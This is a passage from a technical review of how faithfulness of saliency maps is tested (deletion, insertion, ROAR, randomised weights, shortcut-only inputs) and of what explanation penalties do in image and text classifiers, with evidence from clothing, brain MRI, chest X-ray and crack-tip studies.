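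Picard and colleagues prove that this holds for linear models in general. When zeros replace the features, methods that use each feature's value, such as multiplying the gradient by the input, get the best deletion scores. When uniform noise is added to the features, plain gradients score best. Both rankings correctly describe how the model responds, the first to losing a feature and the second to having it disturbed.

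Insertion gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues distrust that stability. They measured how unfamiliar each picture was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from highly unfamiliar pictures, while most of the area under the deletion curve came from nearly intact ones. An insertion score may therefore depend largely on how quickly a method makes the picture familiar to the network again.

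The fills that removed the most information also made the pictures the most unfamiliar. For most fills, the network gave a confident prediction even when the whole picture was fill.

A generative model can fill a removed region with realistic content, but this can restore the evidence that the test removed. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An accurate map ranks the snow first, the test removes it, and the generative model paints in new snow. The prediction doesn't change, so the accurate map gets a poor score. Realistic filling therefore works worst when a model relies on the background, which is often what the test is meant to detect.

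The paper's solution is to compute a separate fill for each network, an image that produces zero activity just before the last layer. This fill removed more information than the standard fills and kept the pictures more familiar. But using a different fill for each network makes scores harder to compare between networks.

Some networks that read their input as a sequence of tokens allow a cleaner removal. One protocol in *READ* drops tokens, so the network processes only the remaining ones, while the other replaces them with the average of the video clip. For text, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes the model on masked inputs so that they are no longer unlike its training data. Performance on normal text stayed the same. However, the test applies only to the fine-tuned model, which may still use different evidence from the original.

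### Retraining after removal

A more thorough way to make altered inputs familiar is to train a new model on them. Hooker and colleagues proposed such a test in 2019 under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the maps of the original model.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with a fill value.
3. Train a new model on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
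4. Repeat with other shares, and with a random ranking for comparison.

If accuracy falls much further than it does with random removal, the map has highlighted pixels that a new model needs. A small fall is hard to interpret, as Decoy MNIST illustrates. The ordinary network there relied on the grey square, so a faithful map would highlight it. ROAR would then remove the square, and the new network would use the digit instead and lose little or no accuracy, which would make the faithful map look worthless.

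Retraining can also distort how good a map looks, because the new model can learn from the outline of the removed area. If the maps of pituitary tumours always cover a spot at the base of the brain, the new model can identify the tumour type from the grey patch there alone. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* lists such leakage of the correct label as a problem with a recursive version of ROAR, which repeats the ranking and retraining.

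Ismail and colleagues compared three removal procedures on MNIST. They took an ordinarily trained network and removed the highest-ranked pixels from its images in each of these ways:

- They replaced the pixels with black and kept the network as it was. This served as the reference, since black carries no information in the background of a digit.
- They replaced the pixels with the mean pixel value and kept the network as it was.
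- They replaced the pixels with the mean pixel value and retrained the network, as in ROAR.

Neither of the procedures with the mean value, both of which researchers use on ordinary photographs, gave a curve similar to the reference. Black is a nearly correct fill for MNIST, though not a perfectly neutral one, since erasing part of an 8 can leave a 3. The paper concludes that removal tests may be unreliable unless researchers know what uninformative content looks like in the data.

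### Why the random-order control matters

Removing enough of any image will eventually change the prediction, so a deletion score means little without the score for a random removal order to compare it with. Two classifiers from 2026 with much the same design got opposite results on the same tests. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small convolutional network to recognise 38 hand signs. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, trained one to recognise diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. Both teams tested maps from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ on 200 images, filling removed regions from a blurred copy of the image. For each score, the table gives the better result of the two methods.

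| Classifier | Deletion, map (lower is better) | Deletion, random | Insertion, map (higher is better) | Insertion, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | 0.081 | 0.211 | 0.888 | 0.605 |
| Plant diseases | 0.340 | 0.225 | 0.932 | 0.902 |

For hand signs, the map clearly beat the random order on both tests. For plant diseases, deleting pixels in the map's order lowered the probability more slowly than deleting them at random. Without that comparison, the deletion score of 0.340 could seem reasonable. The insertion score of 0.932 is better than the one for hand signs, but a random order already reaches 0.902.

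Mandal and colleagues explain that the leaf fills most of the picture and shows signs of disease all over, so plenty of evidence remains after a compact region is removed. The control probably contributes to the result too, because removing pixels in random order damages the leaf's texture everywhere, while following a map removes one patch and leaves the rest intact. A fairer control would remove random patches of the same size and shape as the highlighted one.

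They regard insertion and a masking test as more informative for such pictures, and the maps do better on both. But they make this argument after seeing the results, and the advantage on insertion is only 0.03. Choosing the tests, the fill and the control before seeing any scores would make such a result more convincing.

The masking test multiplies the image by the map and measures the average loss of confidence. On hand signs, the loss was 53.7% for Grad-CAM and 97.4% for the sharper Grad-CAM++. On plants, it was 41.5% and 61.6%. Part of each difference arises because a broader map lets more of the image through, an effect that Huang and Chan also found in text. The deletion and insertion scores for hand signs avoid this problem because they use only the map's ranking. Grad-CAM was more faithful than the sharper map on both, with a lower deletion score (0.081 against 0.110) and a higher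 insertion score (0.888 against 0.774).

### Randomised weights and repeated maps

Some explanation methods mostly trace the edges in an image and would produce a similar map for any network. To test for this, researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones and compute the map again. They may replace all the weights at once, as in *READ*, or work backwards from the last layer. If the map hardly changes, it cannot describe what the network has learned.

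The sign language and plant disease classifiers both passed this test. Their Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform when the final stage and the classification layer had random weights. The plant disease maps passed even though they did worse than a random order on deletion, so passing does not establish that a map ranks the evidence correctly.

Randomising the weights is even less useful for judging explanation penalties. The test can detect a map that doesn't depend on the model's weights, but a penalty shapes the map by changing those weights. If training has produced a misleading map, randomising the weights will normally make it disappear, so the map will pass the test.

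Getting the same map repeatedly doesn't make it faithful either. Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, examined a fake-speech detector whose attention weights indicate which layers of a speech network it draws on. The weights hardly changed when Won recomputed them from resampled data (rank correlation 0.99). Won then set one layer at a time to zero and measured the increase in errors. For recordings played back through a loudspeaker, layers with more attention tended to matter more (correlation 0.62). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28, so the attention weights were a poor guide to which layers the detector used.

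### Held-out explanation methods

When training has penalised one kind of map, another kind can partly check the result. Dembinsky and colleagues penalised plain gradient maps, then examined the trained networks with three methods that use gradients and three that change the input. Of the latter, occlusion covers one patch at a time, while LIME and SHAP hide random combinations of regions and fit a simple model to the outputs.

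The maps from all three gradient methods moved towards the object similarly. The maps made by changing the input moved less, and less consistently. This pattern would be expected if training had changed the gradients more than it changed what the network relies on. A check with a closely related method would have missed this difference, so the held-out method should obtain its scores differently from the guided one.

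Even these methods are less independent than they look, because at least five of the six explain the logit of the predicted class. Adding the same function to every logit would therefore alter their maps too. Applying the held-out methods to probabilities, or to differences between logits, removes this weakness.

### Only the intended evidence, or only the shortcut

If researchers know the shortcut, they can test reliance without any map. Dembinsky and colleagues give each network two kinds of incomplete picture. One keeps the item of clothing and replaces everything else with the mean colour. The other keeps only the shortcut, such as the coloured square, on the same plain background. The difference in accuracy is the network's foreground preference:

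foreground preference = accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on shortcut alone

A network with 80% accuracy on clothing and 30% on squares has a preference of 50 points, and a negative value means that the shortcut works better. This difference also rises if a network gets worse at reading both but loses more accuracy on squares, so one needs to look at the two accuracies as well.

If an object is cut out along its outline, the network would still be able to recognise it from the shape of the hole, such as that of a boot. For shortcut-only pictures, Dembinsky and colleagues therefore use the complete background photograph and fill the object's area with the mean colour. In one of their training objectives, they cover the object with a circle. The method has limits when evidence and shortcut overlap. In one version of their data, a colour tint over the whole picture correlates with the class,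 and no outline can separate the tint from the clothing.

Pictures that show only the square are also unfamiliar to the network, but researchers can test for the same reliance with a complete picture. They can keep the clothing and replace the square with one that goes with another class. If the prediction changes to that class, the network relies on the square. This test can also detect a network that uses the square only when other evidence is present, which the shortcut-only test can miss.

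A planted shortcut can also test the explanation method itself, because researchers can vary how strongly models rely on it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) added a coloured block in a fixed place to between 0% and 100% of the training images and trained a separate classifier at each rate. The more often the block appeared, the more the classifiers relied on it over the real content. The method's scores for the real content fell along with accuracy on clean images, with correlations of 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for everyday scenes. A map that stayed the same across these classifiers would miss the change in what they rely on, though a good correlation does not guarantee that any single map is right.

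### Why two models are harder to compare than two maps

When researchers compare two maps of one model, they test both with the same classifier, the same fill and the same unfamiliar pictures, so the model's response to a grey patch affects both results. When they compare an ordinary model with a penalised one, the two models may respond to the patch differently.

Crothers and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They took versions of BERT and its close relative RoBERTa from a public benchmark, both already trained to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Their macro F1 scores were almost equal, at 90.3 for BERT and 90.7 for RoBERTa, but with the same explanation method their fidelity scores were 30.4 and 11.8 out of 100. RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same on 86% of the comments however many words they masked, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and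 masking words does not make a harmless comment toxic. RoBERTa's low fidelity score may therefore reflect sensible predictions more than poor explanation maps.

Training for robustness changed the fidelity scores unpredictably. On another set of online comments, BERT's score on normal text rose from 10.3 to between 32.1 and 80.5, depending on which attack the training had used. On film reviews, it went from 49.1 to between 45.4 and 49.9. Crothers and colleagues advise against using such scores to compare the interpretability of different models.

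An explanation penalty can cause the same problem. Suppose a penalised brain scan classifier relies on regions A to D in the same order as the ordinary one, but has learned to give less confident predictions when evidence is missing. As the regions are removed, its probability goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.4, 0.35 and 0.33, which is close to an even split among three tumour types. Its deletion score is 0.47 instead of 0.375, which is worse, even though the ranking is just as accurate and the final prediction is more sensible. Saliency-guided training raises a similar concern because it trains a network on masked inputs, which directly changes how the network responds to masking.

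Subtracting the score each model gets with a random ranking corrects for a general difference in robustness between models. Ismail and colleagues did this on artificial time series before comparing ordinary with guided training. The subtraction does not correct for differences that depend on the shape of the removed area, such as whether it is a compact patch or scattered pixels.

The location of the evidence also affects removal scores. In one of Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, the background matched the class in 95% of the training pictures. Training on the clothing alone made the network more accurate on pictures with random backgrounds and raised its foreground preference, but the combined removal score fell for all six explanation methods.

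In another experiment, where the shortcut was the coloured square, a combination of four training objectives produced the same contradiction. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps shifted towards the clothing more than the network's reliance did. A small square is also easy to remove completely, while clothing contains many partly redundant cues. A model can therefore score worse on a removal test because it stopped relying on a shortcut, so the test should not be used to judge which of two models uses better evidence.

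### An experiment that separates the two approaches

Pictures like those of Dembinsky and colleagues are suitable for comparing penalties with restrictions, because the object's outline is known exactly. Suppose there are ten kinds of clothing, and a coloured square matches the class in 95% of the training pictures. Researchers train three models on them:

- an ordinary classifier;
- the same classifier with a penalty on the part of its map that lies outside the clothing;
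- a selector with a predictor of the same design, which receives only the selected pixels.

Each model needs several training runs from different random starting points. The researchers should set the penalty's weight without using pictures with random squares, since somebody facing an unknown shortcut would not have them. Dembinsky and colleagues used such pictures to choose the weights for their main results, so those results show what a penalty can achieve under favourable conditions.

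The table lists the expected results. The ordinary model, which relies mainly on the square, is the reference. The last column applies when the selector has chosen the clothing and the predictor learns nothing from the shape of the selection.

| Test | Penalised model, only the map moved | Penalised model, reliance moved | Restricted model, restriction holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the map on the clothing | rises | rises | high |
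| Held-out maps from changed inputs, using probabilities | stay on the square | move to the clothing | show no effect outside the selection while the mask is fixed |
| Deletion in the map's order, compared with random | little or no advantage | clear advantage | advantage within the selection, no effect outside it while the mask is fixed |
| Exchanging the square | prediction changes as often as in the ordinary model | prediction rarely changes | prediction never changes while the mask is fixed |
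| Accuracy on the square alone | stays high | falls towards 10% | near 10% if the selector leaves the square out |
| Accuracy on the clothing alone | stays low | rises | high |
| Accuracy with random squares | stays low | rises | high |
| Randomising the weights | map changes | map changes | selection changes if the selector's weights are included |

The penalty raises the share of the map on the clothing whether or not it changes what the model relies on, and randomising the weights does not distinguish the two cases either. Exchanging the square is the most direct test. It keeps the picture complete, and the training data contain some mismatched squares, so unfamiliar inputs are unlikely to explain the result. If the exchange changes 60% of the ordinary model's predictions and 58% of the penalised model's, the penalty has changed the map but barely reduced reliance on the square. If it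 changes only 5% of the penalised model's predictions, the penalty has greatly reduced that reliance. A figure such as 35% would indicate a partial reduction.

The researchers should also swap the clothing while leaving the square unchanged. A model that ignores both the square and the clothing would pass the test with squares, but only a model that uses the clothing would change its prediction when the clothing changes.

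For the restricted model, they need to test the exchanged square twice, once with the original mask and once with a new mask that the selector produces from the changed picture. If the original mask leaves out the square and the prediction still changes, the restriction has failed, perhaps because a soft mask lets some of the square through. If the prediction changes only with the new mask, the square is affecting it through the selector. The selector may have picked different pixels, or the shape of its selection may be conveying the class. Checking for the second possibility requires a separate evaluator such as EVAL-X, which a later section describes.

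The selector might also choose the square itself. The predictor would still receive only the selected region, and the selection would show what that was, but accuracy with random squares would be as low as the ordinary model's. For a fair comparison, the selector therefore needs the same outlines as the penalised model. A fourth model could use those outlines only to remove the backgrounds from some of its training pictures. Comparing it with the penalised model would show whether the penalty adds anything beyond the information in the outlines.

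Repeating the experiment with a colour tint instead of a square would be a harder test for the restricted model. The tint also covers the clothing, so even a perfect selection gives the predictor both the right pixels and the shortcut, and it could use either.

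## Evidence from image classifiers with regularised explanations

Dembinsky and colleagues ran much of this experiment, but without a restricted predictor. They took small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes and pasted each item onto a photograph at a random size, angle and position. Three versions of the dataset include a shortcut that also predicts the class: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a colour tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training pictures. In the main test set it matches in 10%, which is chance for ten classes. A fourth version has no shortcut.

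The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained from random weights and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with the four VisFIS objectives added to the ordinary loss. The sufficiency objective uses images showing only the clothing, the uncertainty objective uses images with the clothing removed, and the invariance and alignment objectives constrain the gradient map.

### Four measures of the same networks

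This design is strong because it measures behaviour and explanations separately in the same networks. The table shows the largest average gains, in percentage points, that Dembinsky and colleagues report for ResNet-18 with each group of objectives.

| Objective | Accuracy with random shortcuts | Reliance on the clothing over the shortcut | Share of the map on the clothing | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
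| Sufficiency | up to +4.8 | most reliable increase | modest gains | often falls |
| Uncertainty | rarely improves | unclear, because accuracy on the clothing often falls too | no consistent change | no clear pattern |
| Invariance and alignment | at most +1.6 | smaller and less regular increases | up to +14 | rises in some settings, mainly for gradient maps |

Constraining the explanation map changed the map much more than it changed the classifier's behaviour. Training on the clothing alone changed the behaviour more than the constraint did, although it did not directly reward a better map.

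The gains were largest where the shortcut was strongest, and there was no noteworthy improvement without a shortcut. The ordinary ResNet-18 learned the coloured square especially readily. Even when the square matched the class in only half of the training pictures, the network classified better from the square alone than from the clothing alone. Several objectives that raised accuracy with random shortcuts lowered it on pictures where the shortcut still predicted the class, which is to be expected when a network stops using a useful shortcut.

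Dembinsky and colleagues tried five penalty weights and chose the one that gave the highest accuracy with random shortcuts. Choosing the best of five would probably produce a small gain even if the objective were useless, so the 1.6 points may overstate the effect of constraining the map.

Stronger explanation penalties probably would not have helped much, since the smallest weights already shifted the maps and larger ones added little. It is more plausible that the penalty was too weak for the vision transformer, where the invariance penalty was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss. Ross and colleagues recommend that the two be roughly equal.

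Using all four objectives together improved some results with the coloured square but often greatly reduced accuracy on familiar pictures, so their benefits did not add up. Dembinsky and colleagues suspect that the objectives interfere with each other. They also chose the best weight for each objective separately instead of tuning all four together, so a better combination may exist.

The vision transformer was more robust from the start and had less room to improve, but the conclusions about behaviour and plausibility were the same. Its removal scores rose more often than ResNet-18's, partly because several started lower.

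All these networks were trained with penalties on plain gradient maps, so the results apply most directly to penalties of that kind. The experiment did not include the stronger neighbourhood penalty of Ghitu and colleagues.

### Why the colour tint was hard to remove

Sufficiency worked best with the coloured square and with strongly correlated backgrounds, because a picture that shows only the clothing contains neither. A tint, however, also colours the clothing. The clothing is grey, so a pixel on a shirt has equal red, green and blue values, say 0.6 each. A reddish tint might change them to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, and the network can detect the tint from that pixel alone. A training picture that shows only the shirt therefore still pairs the tint with its label.

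Penalties on the map have the same limitation, because the map shows which pixels the network uses but not which property of those pixels. If a network uses the colour of the shirt and ignores its shape, its map can be entirely on the shirt. Invariance is then zero, and alignment may be nearly perfect.

Uncertainty was the least reliable of the four. In principle it should help here, since it shows the network a tinted background and rewards an undecided answer, but a network could satisfy it by using the tint only when the picture contains clothing. Invariance and alignment compared better with sufficiency on tinted pictures than elsewhere, mainly because sufficiency did worse. Their own gains remained small and irregular.

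Dembinsky and colleagues chose the tint to represent differences between hospitals or recording devices, which can affect an entire medical image. If one hospital's scanner produces slightly brighter images and that hospital treats sicker patients, even a perfect outline of the tumour will not stop a model from relying on brightness, because the tumour is brighter too. Randomly varying the brightness during training might, but someone must first suspect that brightness is the problem.

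### When reliance improves and the removal score falls

Some networks came to rely more on the clothing while their removal scores fell. This can happen if, as Dembinsky and colleagues suspect, the maps changed more than the networks' behaviour did. Suppose the ordinary network draws 80% of its evidence from the square, and its map gives the square 80% of the score. After training, the network draws only half of its evidence from the square, but the map gives the square 10% of the score. The network now uses better evidence, but its map describes it less accurately. A test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first will start with the clothing, and the prediction may hold for several steps because the square is still there.

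This account works less well for sufficiency, which does not penalise the map but also lowered the removal scores when the background was strongly correlated with the class. Another possible reason is that sufficiency training uses images of clothing on a background of the mean colour, and the removal test fills deleted pixels with the same colour. A network trained on such images may keep its prediction for longer as pixels are removed, whatever the order. However, a version of the test that adds noise instead of the mean colour gave similar results, so the shared colour is unlikely to be the whole reason.

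Comparing clothing alone with shortcut alone shows more directly than any of these removal scores whether training changed the evidence the model uses. This comparison is possible only because Dembinsky and colleagues planted the shortcut and knew exactly which pixels contained it. They acknowledge that real confounding is messier and that their findings still need testing on natural shortcuts.

### Brain tumour scans with a shortcut nobody planted

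Akter and colleagues studied a natural case, the public brain tumour dataset in which the surrounding anatomy can reveal the type of tumour. High accuracy on these scans is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on the tumours. The dataset has 3,064 slices from 233 patients, and experienced radiologists outlined every tumour. No other paper that used the dataset had mentioned this shortcut before *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reported it in 2022.

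Akter and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without the contrastive consistency loss of Pillai and colleagues, which rewards Grad-CAM maps that move with the image. They used the outlines only for evaluation. They divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group after training on the other four, so no network was tested on a patient whose images were in its training data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation across the five groups.

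| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 93.63 ± 1.91 | 94.87 ± 1.56 |
| Maps whose highest point is in the tumour (%) | 27.24 ± 3.76 | 36.02 ± 4.00 |
| Share of the map in the tumour (%) | 11.17 ± 1.60 | 18.01 ± 2.70 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

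The last test divides each scan into 70 regions, ranks them by their average value on the map and removes them in that order. The test's score is higher when the probability falls faster.

Both measures of localisation improved by at least about twice the spread between groups. The removal tests gave conflicting results, and none of the changes exceeded the spread. Akter and colleagues conclude that localisation improved without a consistent gain in faithfulness, and they make no claims from small differences between averages. The data support that conclusion, but they do not show that the network's reliance on the tumour stayed the same. With differences this small, it could have risen somewhat, fallen somewhat or not changed. Both networks trained on the same five divisions of the patients, so comparing them within each division would have been more informative than comparing their averages.

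The averages also hide opposite changes in different tumour types. For meningiomas, deletion improved from 0.69 to 0.41 and region removal from 0.44 to 0.53, but insertion worsened from 0.96 to 0.90. For gliomas, insertion improved from 0.81 to 0.92, but region removal worsened from 0.42 to 0.39. Deletion worsened overall despite the large improvement for meningiomas, so it must have worsened for at least one of the other types.

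For pituitary tumours, only 7% of the maps had their highest point in the tumour after ordinary training, and only 3% of the score was there. With the consistency loss, these figures rose to 13% and 5%. Accuracy was above 94% for both networks. The ordinary network's maps did better on deletion (0.07) and region removal (0.91) for pituitary tumours than for the other types. Taken at face value, these results mean that the network recognises these scans by something other than the tumour, and that the maps correctly show this. That would fit the known clue in the anatomy at the base of the brain.

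Alternatively, the network may assign almost any damaged scan to one of the other two types. The probability of a pituitary tumour would then fall sharply as soon as any pixels were removed, whatever the map highlighted, and recover late as pixels were restored. The low insertion score of 0.43 fits this explanation. Removing pixels in random order would help to decide between the two explanations, but Akter and colleagues did not include this test.

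The map's low resolution may also explain some of the weak localisation. For scans of 384 by 384 pixels, the last stage of a ResNet-50 has a grid of 12 by 12 cells. Each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, so even a map centred on a small tumour has much of its score outside the tumour's outline.

The random cropping used in training could even have strengthened the shortcut. Both networks trained on crops that could be as small as 8% of the scan. Many such crops would miss the tumour but keep its label, so the networks could classify them correctly only by using the surroundings. Akter and colleagues warn that the crops may exclude relevant anatomy, but they do not discuss this effect on reliance.

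The study used one dataset, one architecture, one explanation method and one random seed. The spread between the five groups shows how much the results depend on the patients, but not how much they would change with different initial weights. The evaluation also used the Grad-CAM maps that the loss had shaped, without comparing them with maps from a method not used in training. Akter and colleagues did not measure consistency under transformation, which the loss directly rewards. They show a few flipped scans as examples and state that these do not quantify consistency.

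A more direct test of reliance would use the outlines to hide the tumour in every test scan and compare how often the two networks still classify it correctly. If the network trained with the consistency loss did so as often as the other, it could still use the surroundings equally well. The position of the cover could itself reveal the type of tumour, but placing several covers on every scan, at the positions typical of all three types, would reduce that problem.

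### Better generalisation with worse maps

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) had already reported a gap between maps and behaviour in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They initially expected networks that generalise well to have maps that highlight the right anatomy. They created conditions in which a shortcut reverses between training and testing, applied several methods meant to make a network ignore everything outside a mask, and checked whether maps and accuracy improved together.

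In the artificial images, the task was to tell one cross from two, and in training a small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer. In the test images the box was in the opposite corner, so a network that relies on it is always wrong. The real images were chest X-rays. One task was to recognise an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the unhealthy patients came from one of two hospital collections, and in testing 90% came from the other. The second task was to recognise pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front.

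They compared five methods with ordinary training:

- *Masked training* shuffles the pixels outside the mask in every training image. At test time the network sees the whole image.
- *Activation difference* penalises the distance between the network's internal representations of the full image and of the shuffled one.
- *Adversarial training on masks* adds a second network that tries to tell these two representations apart, while the classifier learns to make them indistinguishable. It is unrelated to adversarial training on altered images.
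- *GradMask* penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits outside the mask.
- *Right for the right reasons* is the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

On the artificial images, accuracy and the quality of the maps rose together. The table shows the results on the X-rays when the shortcut reversed, averaged over ten training runs. The first number is the AUC. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and lower values mean that the network follows the reversed shortcut. The second number is the overlap between the mask and the most important parts of the image according to occlusion, which removes one part at a time.

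| Method | Enlarged heart: AUC / overlap | Pneumonia: AUC / overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 / 0.41 | 0.20 / 0.08 |
| Masked training | 0.77 / 0.38 | 0.56 / 0.04 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.04 |
| Adversarial training on masks | 0.68 / 0.40 | 0.62 / 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.49 / 0.08 |
| Right for the right reasons | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.21 / 0.08 |

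For pneumonia, the activation-difference method raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 but halved the overlap with the regions experts had marked. For enlarged hearts, masked training had the best AUC and the lowest overlap. When hospital and disease were uncorrelated, GradMask increased the overlap from 0.49 to 0.53, but the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94. With integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a blank image, the results were similar, and overlap had no positive relation to AUC on either set of X-rays.

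Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be confined to one part of the image. A difference between hospitals, for example, can affect the contrast of the whole X-ray. The maps were a good guide in the artificial images, where the shortcut is a box in a corner. The masks were also crude. The heart mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the X-ray, where the two collections visibly differed, so a map could fall inside the circle without being on the heart. Viviano and colleagues add that a network can learn a pattern from inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns elsewhere at test time.

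The comparison is less fair to some of the methods than it looks. The search for suitable settings covered penalty weights from 0.0001 to 10. In both tasks with a reversed shortcut, it selected 0.0001 for the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, who mostly used 1,000. The two implementations may scale it differently, but the penalty was practically switched off in these tests, so its poor results are weak evidence about how well it can work.

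The success of the activation-difference method on pneumonia is also puzzling. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues let the search try far smaller penalty weights. It settled on about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was 0.71, slightly better than before. They suspect that the penalty has a strong effect even at tiny weights because the marked regions are small. But a penalty with that weight seems unlikely to affect training much, and the improvement may owe more to the learning rate, which the search had set nearly 600 times lower than for ordinary training. Whatever the cause, the networks in the table generalised far better than the ordinary ones and had worse maps, so the maps are a poor guide even if the penalty did not cause the improvement.

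The main results rely on validation data in which the shortcut was reversed, and a developer who doesn't know the shortcut may not have such data. When the validation data had the same correlation as the training data, and every penalty had a weight of 1, no method rose above 0.43 on pneumonia, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. On the enlarged heart, masked training still reached 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues recommend collecting validation images from a different source, which a developer can do without knowing exactly what the shortcut is.

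Reversing a shortcut tests behaviour directly, and ten runs per method are much better than one, so the study provides good evidence that overlap with an expert's mask can be a misleading guide to generalisation. It can't show what evidence the better networks used instead, because it had no equivalent of the clothing-only and shortcut-only pictures. Viviano and colleagues also warn that they tested small samples with extreme shifts, and that other settings might show a stronger relation between overlap and generalisation.

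### Large gains in localisation and small changes in accuracy

More recent work on medical images also often finds that localisation improves greatly while accuracy barely changes. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) also penalises Grad-CAM maps, and, as with the pictures of clothing, a weak penalty was enough to change the maps substantially. At the lowest penalty weight tested, saliency precision rose from 0.140 to 0.553 for one convolutional network and rose similarly for three other networks. With the penalty at full strength, the macro F1 score was higher than after ordinary training for three of the four networks and slightly lower for the fourth.

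Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained 224 networks to recognise seven conditions in chest X-rays. All three of their measures compare the explanation map with boxes drawn by radiologists, so the gain they describe as "spatial faithfulness" is a gain in plausibility. As the penalty became stronger, more of the map's total score fell inside the boxes, but a smaller share of its highest-scoring pixels did, and the maps touched fewer boxes. Median accuracy hardly changed, though accuracy varied more between networks under stronger penalties.

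An explanation penalty can improve a network's maps even on images for which it never received an outline. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) tested this on pictures of manufacturing defects. Localisation on new images improved significantly in four of eight settings with convolutional networks. The ordinary ResNet-50 maps had ranked defect pixels slightly worse than chance, and the penalty corrected this. Improvement on new images shows that the network did not merely memorise the outlines, but it could still have learned a general rule for producing good maps while using other evidence for its predictions.

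*Learning To Focus* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Guiding the network's attention towards the relevant anatomy gave the best accuracy in nearly all settings, across six medical datasets and three architectures. It also beat training on masked images, whereas Dembinsky and colleagues found that showing only the object worked better than constraining the map. On chest X-rays, the networks also coped better with blur, noise and changes in brightness and contrast. The paper suggests that they rely less on background features, which are more sensitive to such changes. That is plausible, but blurring an X-ray doesn't change which hospital it came from or which view it shows. A test that breaks the link between the background and the diagnosis would provide stronger evidence.

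### A target taken from physics

Dembinsky and colleagues object to treating any plausible human annotation as the truth about what a model should use, but they do not conclude that researchers should give up on explanation guidance. They say even a penalty on the map can be useful when the target has a causal basis and fits the process that generated the data. Their example is *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025), a study of cracks in metal.

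The network in that study must mark the tip of a crack in a metal sheet, using a map of how far each point on the sheet has moved under load. After ordinary training, its Grad-CAM maps mostly highlighted the path of the crack, where the measurements often contain artefacts. Fracture mechanics predicts a characteristic stress field around the tip. Talies and colleagues calculated this field for each sample and trained the network to make its explanation maps resemble it, using either a sharp or a gradual boundary around the area of high stress. They also trained networks with deliberately misleading explanation targets in the corners of the image.

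The table gives averages over ten networks for each target. The segmentation loss measures how poorly the marked area matches the true tip. A prediction is valid if it is exactly one connected patch, and the table shows the share of valid predictions on the least familiar test data. It also shows the deletion score before and after the guided phase of training.

| Target for the map | Segmentation loss (lower is better) | Valid predictions | Deletion (lower is better) |
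|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60, unchanged |
| High stress, sharp boundary | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51 to 0.36 |
| High stress, gradual boundary | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47 to 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47 to 0.59 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The targets from physics improved both the segmentation and the deletion score, as supporters of explanation penalties would hope. The misleading targets did not harm the segmentation, whereas random annotations had harmed VisFIS. With the misleading targets, the maps moved towards the corners, though less completely than they had towards the stress field, and the loss stayed level or fell slightly. Talies and colleagues attribute the slight improvement to the network avoiding the artefacts along the crack. The deletion scores also worsened, so at least part of the shift towards the corners was probably a change in the map alone.

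The benefit also depended on the form of the target. With the gradual boundary, the share of valid predictions on the least familiar data was well below that of the unguided networks and varied greatly between runs. This share also counts a single patch in the wrong place as valid, because the data have no labels for checking its position. The lower segmentation loss is better evidence, although it was measured on images from the same type of experiment as the training data, and Talies and colleagues used those same images to select each network at its best point. They did this for every target, so the comparison between targets is fairer than the individual figures.

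Few tasks have a theory that specifies where the evidence should be. Talies and colleagues acknowledge that useful prior knowledge of this sort is rare unless people annotate the images by hand. For a brain scan, the usual substitute is a radiologist's outline. It shows where the tumour is, but not which of its features distinguish one type from another, or whether some of the surrounding tissue is also legitimate evidence.

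## Evidence from text classifiers and visual question answering

Researchers also use explanation penalties to make a text classifier's maps concentrate on the words that people marked as the reason for a label. Several studies have found that classifiers trained this way do better on unfamiliar texts, and have attributed the improvement to greater reliance on the marked words. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) points out that these studies mostly examined the maps they had penalised. It repeats the experiment and adds several held-out explanation methods.

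### Penalising the attention of a sentiment classifier
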